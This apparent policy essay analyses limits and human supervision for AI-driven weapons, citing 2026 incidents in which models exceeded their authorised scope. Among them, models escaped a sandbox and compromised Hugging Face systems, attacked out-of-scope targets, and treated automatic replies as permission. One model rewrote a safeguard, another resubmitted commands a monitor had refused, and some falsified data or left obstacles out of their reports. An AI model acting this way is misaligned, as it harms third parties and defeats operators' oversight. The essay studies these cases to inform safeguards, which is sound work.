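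A capable planner may also do better than the formula suggests, because it learns from each refusal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw something similar in a simulated company network whose builders had left no deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it tried to break in, while its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. The successors formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built their own tools. A misconfigured router also helped them by making protected systems easier to reach than AISI had intended. AISI had told the models to attack the network, so the result isn't evidence of disobedience, but it shows how quickly newer models can overcome a barrier that stopped an earlier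 one every time.

AI may also improve the check, which would lower q, and there is some evidence for this. In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules and several hours for a later one, a roughly 40-fold improvement. However, they could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested.

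OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes a test in which an outside company, Gray Swan, hid malicious instructions in material that a model would read while working. Gray Swan estimated that an attacker making 15 attempts would have a 27.0% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-5.6 Sol and an 8.5% chance against GPT-6 Astra. If the attempts were independent and every scenario equally hard, the chance per attempt would have fallen from about 2.1% to 0.6%. That is a large improvement, but on the same assumptions an attacker who made 53 attempts against GPT-6 Astra would again have a 27% chance of succeeding at least once.

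As the table shows, q has to fall about as fast as N rises for the risk to stay level. Nobody knows which will change faster inside a weapon system. Judging a proposed strike usually takes less work than devising one, which gives the check an advantage. Designers can also limit N directly, without better AI. For example, they could make the system stop and ask a person after three refusals. The drawback is that it would sometimes stop when a fourth, lawful plan would have worked.

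### What training teaches

Developers cannot show a model every situation it will meet, so a learned limit depends on the model drawing the right lesson from the examples. Suppose that in every practice mission, the radar-hunting model found enough radars on the east bank to succeed. It might learn never to attack across the river, or it might learn not to do so only while there are targets on the east bank. Both rules produce the same behaviour throughout training, so the developers could not see the difference until all the radars had moved across the river.

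Training can also reward a system for breaking the limit if the developers don't notice the violation. This seems to have contributed to the July incident. OpenAI was testing its models on difficult cybersecurity tasks in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models got around the controls and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of this. Nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face, but they were looking for the answers to their test tasks.

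OpenAI searched the training records for the source of this behaviour. In one practice task, a model had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the page it was using had no way to set the time. The model took administrator control of the machine, changed the time, and received its reward. In another, the model had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, and earned the reward by obtaining the original and copying it. The technical report shows that such probing became more common over part of the research model's training. OpenAI adds that users often want a model to find a hidden shortcut, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise.

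The problem was worse on harder tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some may have been impossible. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the test, but they were 93% of the tasks that the AI agents (models carrying out long tasks on their own) discussed on an improvised message board, where they shared what they had found. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the message board. Making a model give up more easily would have made it safer in this test, but at the expense of its usefulness for almost everything else.

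The isolation from the internet was an outside limit, and it also failed, because it depended on software with flaws that OpenAI didn't know about. Staff had a chance to step in on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert, but they traced the activity to the test and advised that they didn't need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several missed warnings. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its designers or operators intend.

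An air force could repeat the training mistake without any hacking. If its simulator wrongly counted every destroyed radar as a success, including those west of the river, the planning model would earn points for crossing the river, and each practice mission would strengthen the habit.

### Leaving the authorised scope

In several other cases in 2026, models acted outside their authorised scope, the set of targets and actions their operators had permitted. All of these cases came from computer security, where developers and governments test whether models can carry out attacks.

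Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in July that its models had accessed three organisations' systems without permission during its own tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) attributes this to a misconfiguration that left a test environment connected to the open internet. In such an environment, a model could more easily mistake a real organisation for part of the exercise.

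AISI had a similar incident later that month. It ran 122 tests in which models had to break into a simulated network, and it let them use the internet to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

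AISI partly blames its own setup. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems outside it, but didn't explicitly state how the agents could and could not use the internet. The programmer Simon Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets, given their open internet access and disabled safety filters. But faulty prompts cannot explain every case, because AISI found that some agents left their scope even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

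AISI then built a simulation to study the behaviour safely, in which other AI models stood in for the internet. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in the simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. According to Help Net Security, GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%. OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber activity were off. AISI thinks the main weakness of the results is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation.

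The operators' wording of the scope made a very large difference. In an earlier round of the same research, described in the system card, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets on the simulated internet in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet. When AISI ruled the internet out more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from the model treating anything not forbidden as allowed, a tendency OpenAI also describes in its coding work. This is another reason to give a weapon a list of the targets it may attack, instead of those it must spare.

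The two remaining runs are harder to explain as misunderstanding. In the runs where AISI looked most closely, the model's written reasoning always addressed what was in scope, but the model often went ahead anyway. It tried to ask for permission in 81% of cases, but received only automatic replies. In 27% of cases it carried on, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the reply was automatic. A drone system that behaved the same way might ask to strike across the river, receive an automatic message that its signal had arrived, and treat that as approval, even though the rules required a human to confirm the strike and none had.

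OpenAI had the same difficulty with its next model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. It had also paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI added this outside limit because it could not yet rely on the systems to keep to the limits they had learned in training.

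### Evidence that training improves obedience

OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite of AISI's simulation. The system card compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in situations where a model might break a restriction, and the newer model did much better in all the situations listed below.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a refusal by a second model that checks its actions | 5% | 0% |
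| Looked for a way around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system planted next to a very hard task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions left on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended harmful outcome in office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

The first row resembles the search against an imperfect check. In nearly all of its failures there, GPT-5.6 Sol resubmitted much the same command after the checking model had refused it. A model that accepts the refusal keeps N small, which makes even a mediocre check much more useful. Training the planner to accept refusals may achieve as much as improving the check.

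The third row is the best evidence that a learned limit can carry over to new situations. OpenAI designed this test after the Hugging Face incident, using the hardest tasks from the same set. The company had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks, but says it built no practice tasks to match this test. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the off-limits system, and it solved only 1.3% of the tasks legitimately. So in nearly every run it failed at its task and stayed within its limit, as a commander would want the radar-hunting system to do once the radars had crossed the river.

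OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models. Its monitoring software flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for GPT-6 Astra. The rates are very low, but some of the remaining cases would matter in a weapon. In one, a user asked for an urgent software release from an unreviewed version of the code, and a safeguard blocked it. The model rewrote the safeguard to allow an exception and tried again. A check is independent of the system only if the system can't edit it. The Geneva draft covered this with its assurance that only a human can change a weapon's parameters.

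Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, also found an improvement. In a simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. Apollo warned that low rates of misbehaviour were not strong evidence about the model's alignment, because Apollo had little time and the model often remarked that it was being tested.

GPT-6 Astra obeyed its limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests and worse in AISI's. Skill may explain part of the difference, because AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks, and a more capable model completes more of the attacks it starts. But AISI also reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out several kinds of unsanctioned activity at a higher rate than the older models, so skill is probably not the only cause. The situations also differed. In OpenAI's test, the forbidden system was part of the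 equipment around the task, while in AISI's simulation the model had internet access that nobody had clearly allowed or forbidden. The training seems to have carried over to some unfamiliar situations and not to others, and no one could have predicted which.

Progress since then looks slower. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean that developers are losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenges harder. That may be too pessimistic a conclusion to draw from one release. But a constant rate of disobedience becomes more dangerous as models improve, because the occasional system that acts outside its scope will be more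 capable when it does.

### From computer networks to weapons

None of these incidents involved a physical weapon, and most weapons run narrow software that couldn't have behaved this way. The evidence applies mainly to systems that armies are beginning to use or might use soon, such as models that propose targets, plan strikes or direct groups of drones. It applies most directly to military cyber operations, where the tools and targets are the same kind as in the tests.

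Computer networks also make disobedience unusually easy. An agent on a network can try thousands of approaches in a night because each failure uses up almost nothing, while a drone that flies to the wrong place has used up its battery. But the number of plans in the formula is the number the system considers, and planning software can consider thousands of strikes before anything takes off. Physical constraints therefore hinder disobedience less than this comparison suggests when the planning happens on a computer and the check comes before launch.

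Critics of the tests are right that the testers had switched safeguards off. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that using the instructions and software setup from its coding product could cut the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of its former level. It also found that its checking model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined from the July incident. An army could write similar instructions and add a similar check.

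A military model could not use all the safeguards of a commercial one. Commercial filters block dangerous cyber work in general, and a filter that blocks attacks would make a model that plans attacks useless. A military model has to destroy some things and leave others alone, so it needs finer limits to separate the two. In this respect, a model tested with its filters off is closer to a weapon than an ordinary chatbot is.

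Tracing some of these failures to misconfiguration is not very reassuring either. AISI's faulty prompts and Anthropic's open connection were mistakes by well-resourced organisations working in peacetime. Armies make such mistakes under much worse conditions, as the gunship crew at Kunduz did when they took off without their list of protected sites. Impossible tasks, which seem to have led OpenAI's models to exceed their limits, are also common in war. An order to destroy every radar by nightfall may be impossible to carry out lawfully, and whoever writes it may not know that.

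OpenAI and AISI differ somewhat on which kind of limit to rely on. OpenAI's system card calls the model's own alignment the main protection in a large public release and says there is no substitute for it. AISI concludes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". For weapons, AISI's principle seems better wherever a simple device can enforce the limit. A separate navigation receiver could cut the arming circuit whenever a drone was west of the river, regardless of the planning software's output, as long as jamming hadn't misled the receiver and the software couldn't alter it. A timer could do the same at nightfall. Neither device could establish whether an object on the east bank was a radar, or whether its crew had just surrendered. For limits that depend on such facts, designers would still have to rely on a more complicated check, the model's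 training, or a person watching.

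## Human supervision when machines act faster and in greater numbers

Armies can arrange human supervision of a weapon in three ways.

- Approval: the weapon finds a target and waits until a person authorises the attack. Soldiers describe the human as "in the loop".
- Veto: the weapon goes ahead unless a person stops it. The human is "on the loop".
- Preset bounds: before launch, a person sets the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and nobody intervenes afterwards. The human is "out of the loop".

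Requiring human approval for each attack is the most demanding form of supervision. The supervisor needs a picture clear enough to judge, time to study it, and a working two-way radio link at the moment of attack. A crew may have minutes to look at a parked missile launcher, but a missile flying at 700 metres a second reaches a ship less than 29 seconds after the radar detects it 20 kilometres away. Defensive systems such as Aegis can therefore fire without approval unless a supervisor stops them.

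A veto saves time because the weapon doesn't wait for approval, but the supervisor must then abort the attack before the weapon strikes. Suppose a drone flying at 40 metres a second selects a lorry 800 metres away and will strike it in 20 seconds. The picture takes two seconds to reach the supervisor, who needs ten seconds to recognise an ambulance and two more to send the order to abort, leaving six seconds to spare. If a second drone selects a target at the same moment, the supervisor can't start checking it until 12 seconds have passed and will finish at 22 seconds, two seconds after the drone has struck.

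If a supervisor had had to approve each strike, the second drone would have circled and perhaps lost its target. The army therefore tends to miss some attacks when a supervisor who must approve them is overloaded, as long as the supervisor doesn't start approving everything. When the supervisor has only a veto, strikes they have no time to examine go ahead, which puts any civilians near the target at risk.

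Preset limits don't require a communications link or quick reactions from the operator, but they do require good information before launch, and that information must stay true until the weapon has finished. The operator also gives up control and, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, may not know which target the weapon will strike, or when and where.

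### When the link fails

A drone that needs human approval to attack can't get it when its link is jammed, so it must go home or crash without attacking. For a weapon that attacks unless a supervisor vetoes the strike, the designers have to decide in advance what happens when the link drops. If the weapon stops, the enemy can disarm it with a jammer. If it carries on, only its preset bounds limit it while the supervisor can't see it. An army could truthfully describe such a drone as supervised and still be unable to stop most of its strikes.

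An army that expects jamming will want weapons that can complete an attack without an operator. Target lock is a compromise, since a person still chooses the target but may be unable to cancel the attack once the link fails. Drones that trail an optical-fibre cable avoid radio jamming and keep the pilot in control, though the cable limits their range and can snag or break. Neither method lets a person choose targets for a drone that has to search for them beyond the reach of any link.

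### Three seconds per decision

Weapons can be too numerous to supervise properly even when the link is perfect. If n weapons each propose r targets a minute, a single supervisor has 60/(nr) seconds for each proposal. With 20 weapons each proposing one target a minute, the supervisor has three seconds for each. The table shows how many supervisors the same 20 weapons would need if each proposal were reviewed for longer.

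| Time spent on each proposal | Proposals one supervisor can review in a minute | Supervisors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 20 | 1 |
| 20 seconds | 3 | 7 |
| 1 minute | 1 | 20 |
| 5 minutes | 0.2 | 100 |

If one supervisor insists on 20 seconds per proposal, 17 proposals go unreviewed every minute. After ten minutes, 170 are waiting, and the last of them will wait almost an hour, by which time most vehicles will have moved.

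These figures also assume that supervisors never pause, which is unrealistic. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. With 16 missiles, the participants performed significantly worse and understood the situation less well. The results suggested that performance drops once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time. At that limit, 20 weapons would need 29 supervisors to give every proposal a full minute, which would remove most of the reduction in staff that made the weapons attractive.

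One proposal a minute is a high rate, and real weapons over empty country might go hours without making one. Software could also filter the proposals and pass on only the best. But then the filter does much of the selecting, and the supervisor never sees its mistakes in discarding proposals or ranking the rest.

### Limits that give the time back

A commander can recover some of this time by making decisions about the whole mission before launch. Suppose the 20 weapons may attack only armoured vehicles inside a marked area around an enemy airfield, for 30 minutes, with at most two attacks each, or 40 in total. If the staff spend an hour studying the area beforehand, that is 90 seconds for each possible attack instead of three seconds. Most of what they need to know, such as whether a public road crosses the area or farmers work there, is the same for all 40 attacks, so each attack benefits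 from more than 90 seconds of study.

The duration matters because it determines how much can change after the staff have finished looking. If civilian vehicles enter the area at random, at an average rate of λ an hour, the chance that at least one enters during a mission of T hours is:

1 − e^(−λT)

At an average of one vehicle an hour, the chance that at least one arrives is 39% during a 30-minute mission and 98% during a four-hour one. Civilians may travel in groups, or all flee at once when they hear the first explosion, which would make the real chance harder to predict.

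The cap on attacks stops the weapons after 40 strikes, even if the software fails completely and marks every car as a tank. A good map or classifier cannot guarantee this, and neither can a supervisor who has three seconds per decision.

This still doesn't let the commander look at each target. Nobody will see a crew climbing out with their hands up, or notice that an armoured vehicle is carrying the wounded. The trade-off makes sense where the location rules out most mistakes, but much less sense in a town, where each target has to be judged separately.

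### How people review a machine's advice

Even a supervisor with enough time may not use it well. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss things because the machine hasn't pointed them out. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students did a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed about 3%. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although their other instruments showed that it was wrong.

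These were students, and no one's life depended on their answers. A more recent experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), is closer to targeting. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice they believed came from an AI system or from a person. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that training can help, but that a short introductory course might lead operators to rely on AI too much.

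In December 2025, the Geneva expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS) provisionally agreed in its draft that states should take measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". A serious measure would have to change the supervisor's working conditions. For instance, the army could mix known false targets into the proposals and measure how many each supervisor catches, or require supervisors to record an independent reason for each approval. Either measure would slow the process down, and that is partly its purpose.

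### What is known about Lavender

The best-known evidence about human review of targets in wartime concerns Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. People formally decided on the attacks, so it wasn't an autonomous weapon. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the investigation, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. It also reported that the army gave officers sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists after a sample check found about 90% of the marks correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

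The Israeli military denied the central claims. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether a person was a militant. It said analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that attacking it was lawful.

In both accounts, Israeli analysts used a data system when identifying targets. The review time, the error rate and the number of people marked remain allegations. They deserve weight because several people with direct knowledge made them and agreed on the main points, but no outside investigator has been able to check them against the military's records.

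If the figures are right, checking that the target was a man would have caught very few of the errors, because a wrongly marked civilian was usually also a man, perhaps one with a militant's name or old telephone. A 10% error rate across the whole list would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, though the list is not a count of the people the army attacked. A reviewer could find these mistakes only with information that Lavender had not used or had misread, and 20 seconds would leave little time to examine it.

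The lack of time also seems to have been partly a choice. Giving ten minutes to each of 37,000 names would take about 6,200 hours. Fifteen officers working 40-hour weeks could do that in about ten weeks, and an army at war can find 15 officers. The army would still have had to check who was nearby just before each strike, often in a hurry, but it could have established much earlier whether the person was a militant.

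Rules that apply only to autonomous weapons would not cover a system like Lavender, which proposes people for attack and waits for a person's approval, however little that person knows about the target. If states regulated autonomous weapons strictly but left decision-support systems alone, a government could avoid the rules by adding a three-second human approval.

### AI and the targets in Iran

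There is less public information about the 2026 war with Iran. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a campaign paper, states that reports have linked American military AI in Iran to serious harm to civilians. It refers readers to a March Bloomberg report about the US military's reliance on AI to speed up its operations. Shoker and Dorsey go further, claiming that language models helped choose targets there.

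The claim that AI helped American forces select targets faster therefore has reasonable support. The campaign's claim about civilian harm is an allegation, and its paper identifies no particular strike, review time or error rate. The attack on the school in Minab shows that a wrong target can get through an advanced army's procedures. To count it as a failure of human review of AI, investigators would need to know whether software had proposed the school, what the reviewers saw, and how long they looked. Anews likewise notes that public information about attacks with autonomous weapons often doesn't establish how far people were involved.

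Speed could have helped or harmed civilians. An army that finds targets in minutes instead of hours could use the time saved to check them or to strike more of them. The total number of strikes in Iran doesn't show which happened, but governments could settle the question by publishing how much time reviewers spent on each strike.

### Paragraph 36 and the July draft

The main international text on supervision is paragraph 36 of the report that the expert group adopted in September 2026. The July draft of that paragraph recognised the need for human control and judgement and listed ways to exercise them. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) summarised the list shortly before the final negotiations, and the ICRC urged states to keep its "current level of detail".

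The adopted text still requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict and includes measures for exercising them, as the chair told the United Nations preparatory meeting a week later. The table compares the two versions using his account, the list of cuts published by Human Rights Watch and Turkey's statement on the evening of adoption. "Probably kept" means that none of these three sources mentions a deletion or reproduces the wording.

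| Subject | July draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Human control and judgement needed | Kept, with the phrase apparently changed to "control and human judgement" |
| Chain of command | A human can assess compliance with law and ethics | Probably kept, but without ethics |
| Limits on operations | Scale, type of target, time, space and number of attacks | Probably kept |
| Changes to targets and mission | Only a human can make them | A provision on mission parameters remains in 36(d), but its exact strength is unclear |
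| Stopping the weapon | Ability to deactivate or neutralise it | Probably kept |
| Predictability and reliability (July's paragraph 39) | Required | Removed |

The new word order may matter because a government could read "control and human judgement" as allowing automatic control as long as a person exercises judgement somewhere, such as when planning the mission. Human Rights Watch had strongly recommended linking "human" to both nouns, presumably because a computer can also exercise control. The chair and Turkey both used the new wording afterwards.

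The earlier December 2025 text from the CCW GGE on LAWS was more specific about supervision. It called for limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, so that the people responsible could anticipate and control the effects. The system was not to modify its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. States were also to ensure that a weapon could be deactivated in time "and/or" could destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

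That version did not require a person to approve each strike, and because of the "and/or" it did not require a veto either. A drone with no radio could comply if a timer disarmed it after 30 minutes. The text essentially described preset limits with a responsible commander, and the July summary reads the same way.

How much a weapon may change its own mission was still in dispute two days before the end of the talks. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, the chair explains that he used "material" throughout the revised draft because words such as "substantially" were ambiguous. "Material" is only slightly better. Moving a search area by 50 metres to allow for wind is surely immaterial and extending it over a village is surely material, but many possible changes fall between the two. A numerical limit on changes in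 the mission order would settle the question better than any adjective.

Deleting the requirement of predictability and reliability probably weakens supervision more than any change within paragraph 36. A commander who only sets bounds depends entirely on knowing how the weapon will behave within them, whereas someone who approves each strike can cope with a fairly unpredictable weapon because they see every proposal. Paragraph 32 of the July draft prohibited weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires, and Turkey's statement indicates that a paragraph 32 survived. If its substance survived too, some requirement of foresight remains, but not the explicit duty to show that the targeting functions are predictable.

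Before the adoption, Turkey stated a general reservation that the report creates no new legal obligations, and also said how it interpreted the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, it understood the references to control and human judgement not to require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood 36(d) to allow a weapon to act on its own, including to navigate and protect itself, within mission parameters that a human has authorised.

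Turkey seems right about constant control, since the earlier drafts never demanded it. It is less clear whether the paragraph adds anything to existing law. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the negotiators moved the idea of human judgement and control from the part of the draft that restated existing law to the part setting obligations specific to autonomous weapons. This suggests that at least some of them thought it was new. Russia told the preparatory meeting that states themselves should decide on the forms and methods of control, which would leave very little for anyone else to check.

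A drone that protects itself by dodging a missile harms nobody, but one that fires at whatever it classifies as a threat has selected a target, possibly one its commander never considered. It is safer to treat defensive fire as another kind of attack, with its own limits on type, place and number.

### The American standard

The United States has its own rule, Defense Department Directive 3000.09. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) still cites the January 2023 edition as the most common source for a definition of autonomous weapons. The directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government told the Geneva talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. This judgement can consist of decisions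 about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require manual control.

The directive is more specific about what the weapon must do. It sets the American time limit on engagements described earlier and applies the same rule to their area. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, and they must have clear procedures for switching the weapon on and off. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts some weapons that operators supervise, including defences against sudden or massed attacks on ships and bases.

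The directive has a stronger internal procedure than the drafts of paragraph 36 but a weaker list of limits. It doesn't require a cap on the number of attacks in every operation. Both the directive and the drafts would allow a commander to launch 20 weapons without individually approving any of their strikes. They differ more in emphasis, since "judgment" can end at launch, while "control" suggests that somebody can still affect what happens afterwards. But even this difference is small if a disarming timer counts as control.

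### When the machine judges better

So far the supervisor has been a safeguard against the machine's mistakes. If machines become better than people at recognising targets and judging doubtful cases, the supervisor's interventions could become a source of error.

Let e be the share of the machine's proposed strikes that are wrong, c the share of wrong strikes that the supervisor stops, and b the share of correct strikes that the supervisor blocks. Out of N proposals, the supervisor stops Nec wrong strikes and blocks N(1 − e)b correct ones. The table uses 1,000 proposals, with c at 60% and b at 5%.

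| Wrong proposals per 1,000 | Wrong strikes stopped | Wrong strikes that go ahead | Correct strikes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 45 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | about 50 |

The supervisor reduces total errors from 100 to 85 with the weaker machine but raises them from 5 to about 52 with the better one. Judging only by the number of errors, the army would do better to use the better machine without a supervisor.

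But the two kinds of mistake harm different people. A supervisor who can only stop strikes never causes a wrong one, and still saves civilians in three cases out of five. The army in return misses about 50 military targets, some of which may later kill its own soldiers. It may decide that this is too many, but it shouldn't describe removing the supervisor as a gain in accuracy for everyone. The case for removal is strongest in missile defence, where a mistaken veto lets the missile hit a ship or a city. It is also strong where supervisors can add or switch targets, because they can cause wrongful strikes that the machine would have avoided.

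Supervisors may also get worse at catching errors as the machine improves, because people are poor at noticing rare events. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures similar to baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. A supervisor who sees five wrong proposals in a thousand may well stop fewer than three. Inserting false targets for practice would make wrong proposals appear more often and might keep supervisors alert, as long as approving a false target by mistake couldn't release a real weapon.

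It would make more sense to use supervisors for what they know and the machine doesn't. Supervisors who overrule an excellent classifier because a vehicle "looks wrong" will usually be mistaken, but they have good reason to stop an attack if they have just heard about a ceasefire or know that the next day's offensive has been postponed. No camera could supply that information. Staff could be told to intervene freely when they have such information, and very rarely when they only doubt the classification.

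Hepworth and colleagues argue that "meaningful human control", an older phrase for the human role, is based on the assumption that machines have little autonomy, and that it encourages micromanagement. They instead propose a model of supervision called "meaningful human command". It is based on mission command, a practice in which leaders set the intent, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and trust subordinates to choose the method. Leaders also set rules and constraints and monitor progress, so a commander who follows this practice stays involved after launching the weapons.

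The comparison with human subordinates has limits. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge some of them, answering "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several principles of mission command. Mission command requires trust, which depends on competence in the assigned task, and good judgement in desert battles is little evidence of good judgement in a town. Unlike a machine, a human subordinate can also be punished for ignoring the commander's intent. In AISI's simulation, some models asked for permission and carried on after receiving an automatic reply. Such models would be dangerous to trust with broad intent, however well they chose targets. Better judgement about targets therefore justifies fewer interventions inside the bounds, but not loosening the bounds or letting the machine redraw them.

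The law also supports keeping people in charge of a weapon's purpose and limits because, as the December text from the CCW GGE on LAWS confirms, responsibility stays with states and individuals however accurate the machine is. A very capable system can establish that a bridge carries military supplies and estimate how many people are on it, but people have to answer for deciding whether to fight for the surrounding valley and how many civilian deaths to risk for it.

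Even that role could become a formality. If planning software recommends the area, duration and number of attacks, a commander who has to approve 60 missions an hour has one minute to check each set of bounds. Automation bias would affect these approvals as it does the approval of individual targets, but with more at stake, because one careless approval could authorise 40 strikes. An army could prevent this by limiting how many missions one commander may authorise in an hour, but it would have to accept delays in using some of its weapons.

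## Testing a limit and proving to others that it is in force

A commander who relies on preset bounds has to know before launch that the weapon will keep to them. A rival government that accepted the same bounds wants to know this too, but it has much less evidence than the owner, who can test the weapon as often as money allows, because it usually can't get near the weapon.

### The legal review of new weapons

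Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers reviewing a new rifle can focus on the ammunition and the wounds it causes, because trained soldiers choose the targets. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, so lawyers also need figures on how often it selects the wrong ones, and where. They might approve it only for open desert, or only for missions under 30 minutes.

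Each state does its own review, and the Protocol gives no outside body the job of checking the result, so a rival learns very little from hearing that a weapon has passed. Neither the United States nor Turkey has joined the Protocol, though the United States' own military rules require similar reviews. On the last day of the September talks, according to the United Nations transcript, Turkey put on record its understanding that states would conduct the reviews in paragraph 37 of the expert group's report in line with their own obligations, and that nothing in the report required them to share source code or training data. The December 2025 draft from the CCW GGE on LAWS only encouraged states to exchange their review practices voluntarily, bearing in mind national security and commercial secrets.

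Reviewers may also struggle to decide what counts as the weapon. Earlier drafts of the UN definition spoke of "functionally integrated" components, but the adopted one covers weapons and technological components "operating together". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari points out that in a military network, one sensor may find a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may identify it, and a third unit may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. He thinks states might then have to review sensors and software that aren't weapons because they could feed into an autonomous attack. Ten types of sensor, five programs and eight types of launcher could form 400 combinations, and a good test result for one may not hold for the others.

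### How many trials it takes

Suppose the reviewers want to show that a weapon marks fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as a target. Engineers drive civilian vehicles past it and count the mistakes. If the weapon fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the engineers need enough trials that a weapon with a rate of p would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

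(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

When p is small, this gives n of about 3/p. The last column of the table assumes 100 trials a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | about 8 years |

A weapon can still pass after one failure, but the number of trials required rises from about 3/p to about 4.7/p, where p is the highest failure rate the reviewers accept. A weapon that meets their standard can also easily fail the test. If reviewers require a rate below 1 in 1,000, a weapon with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 30,000.

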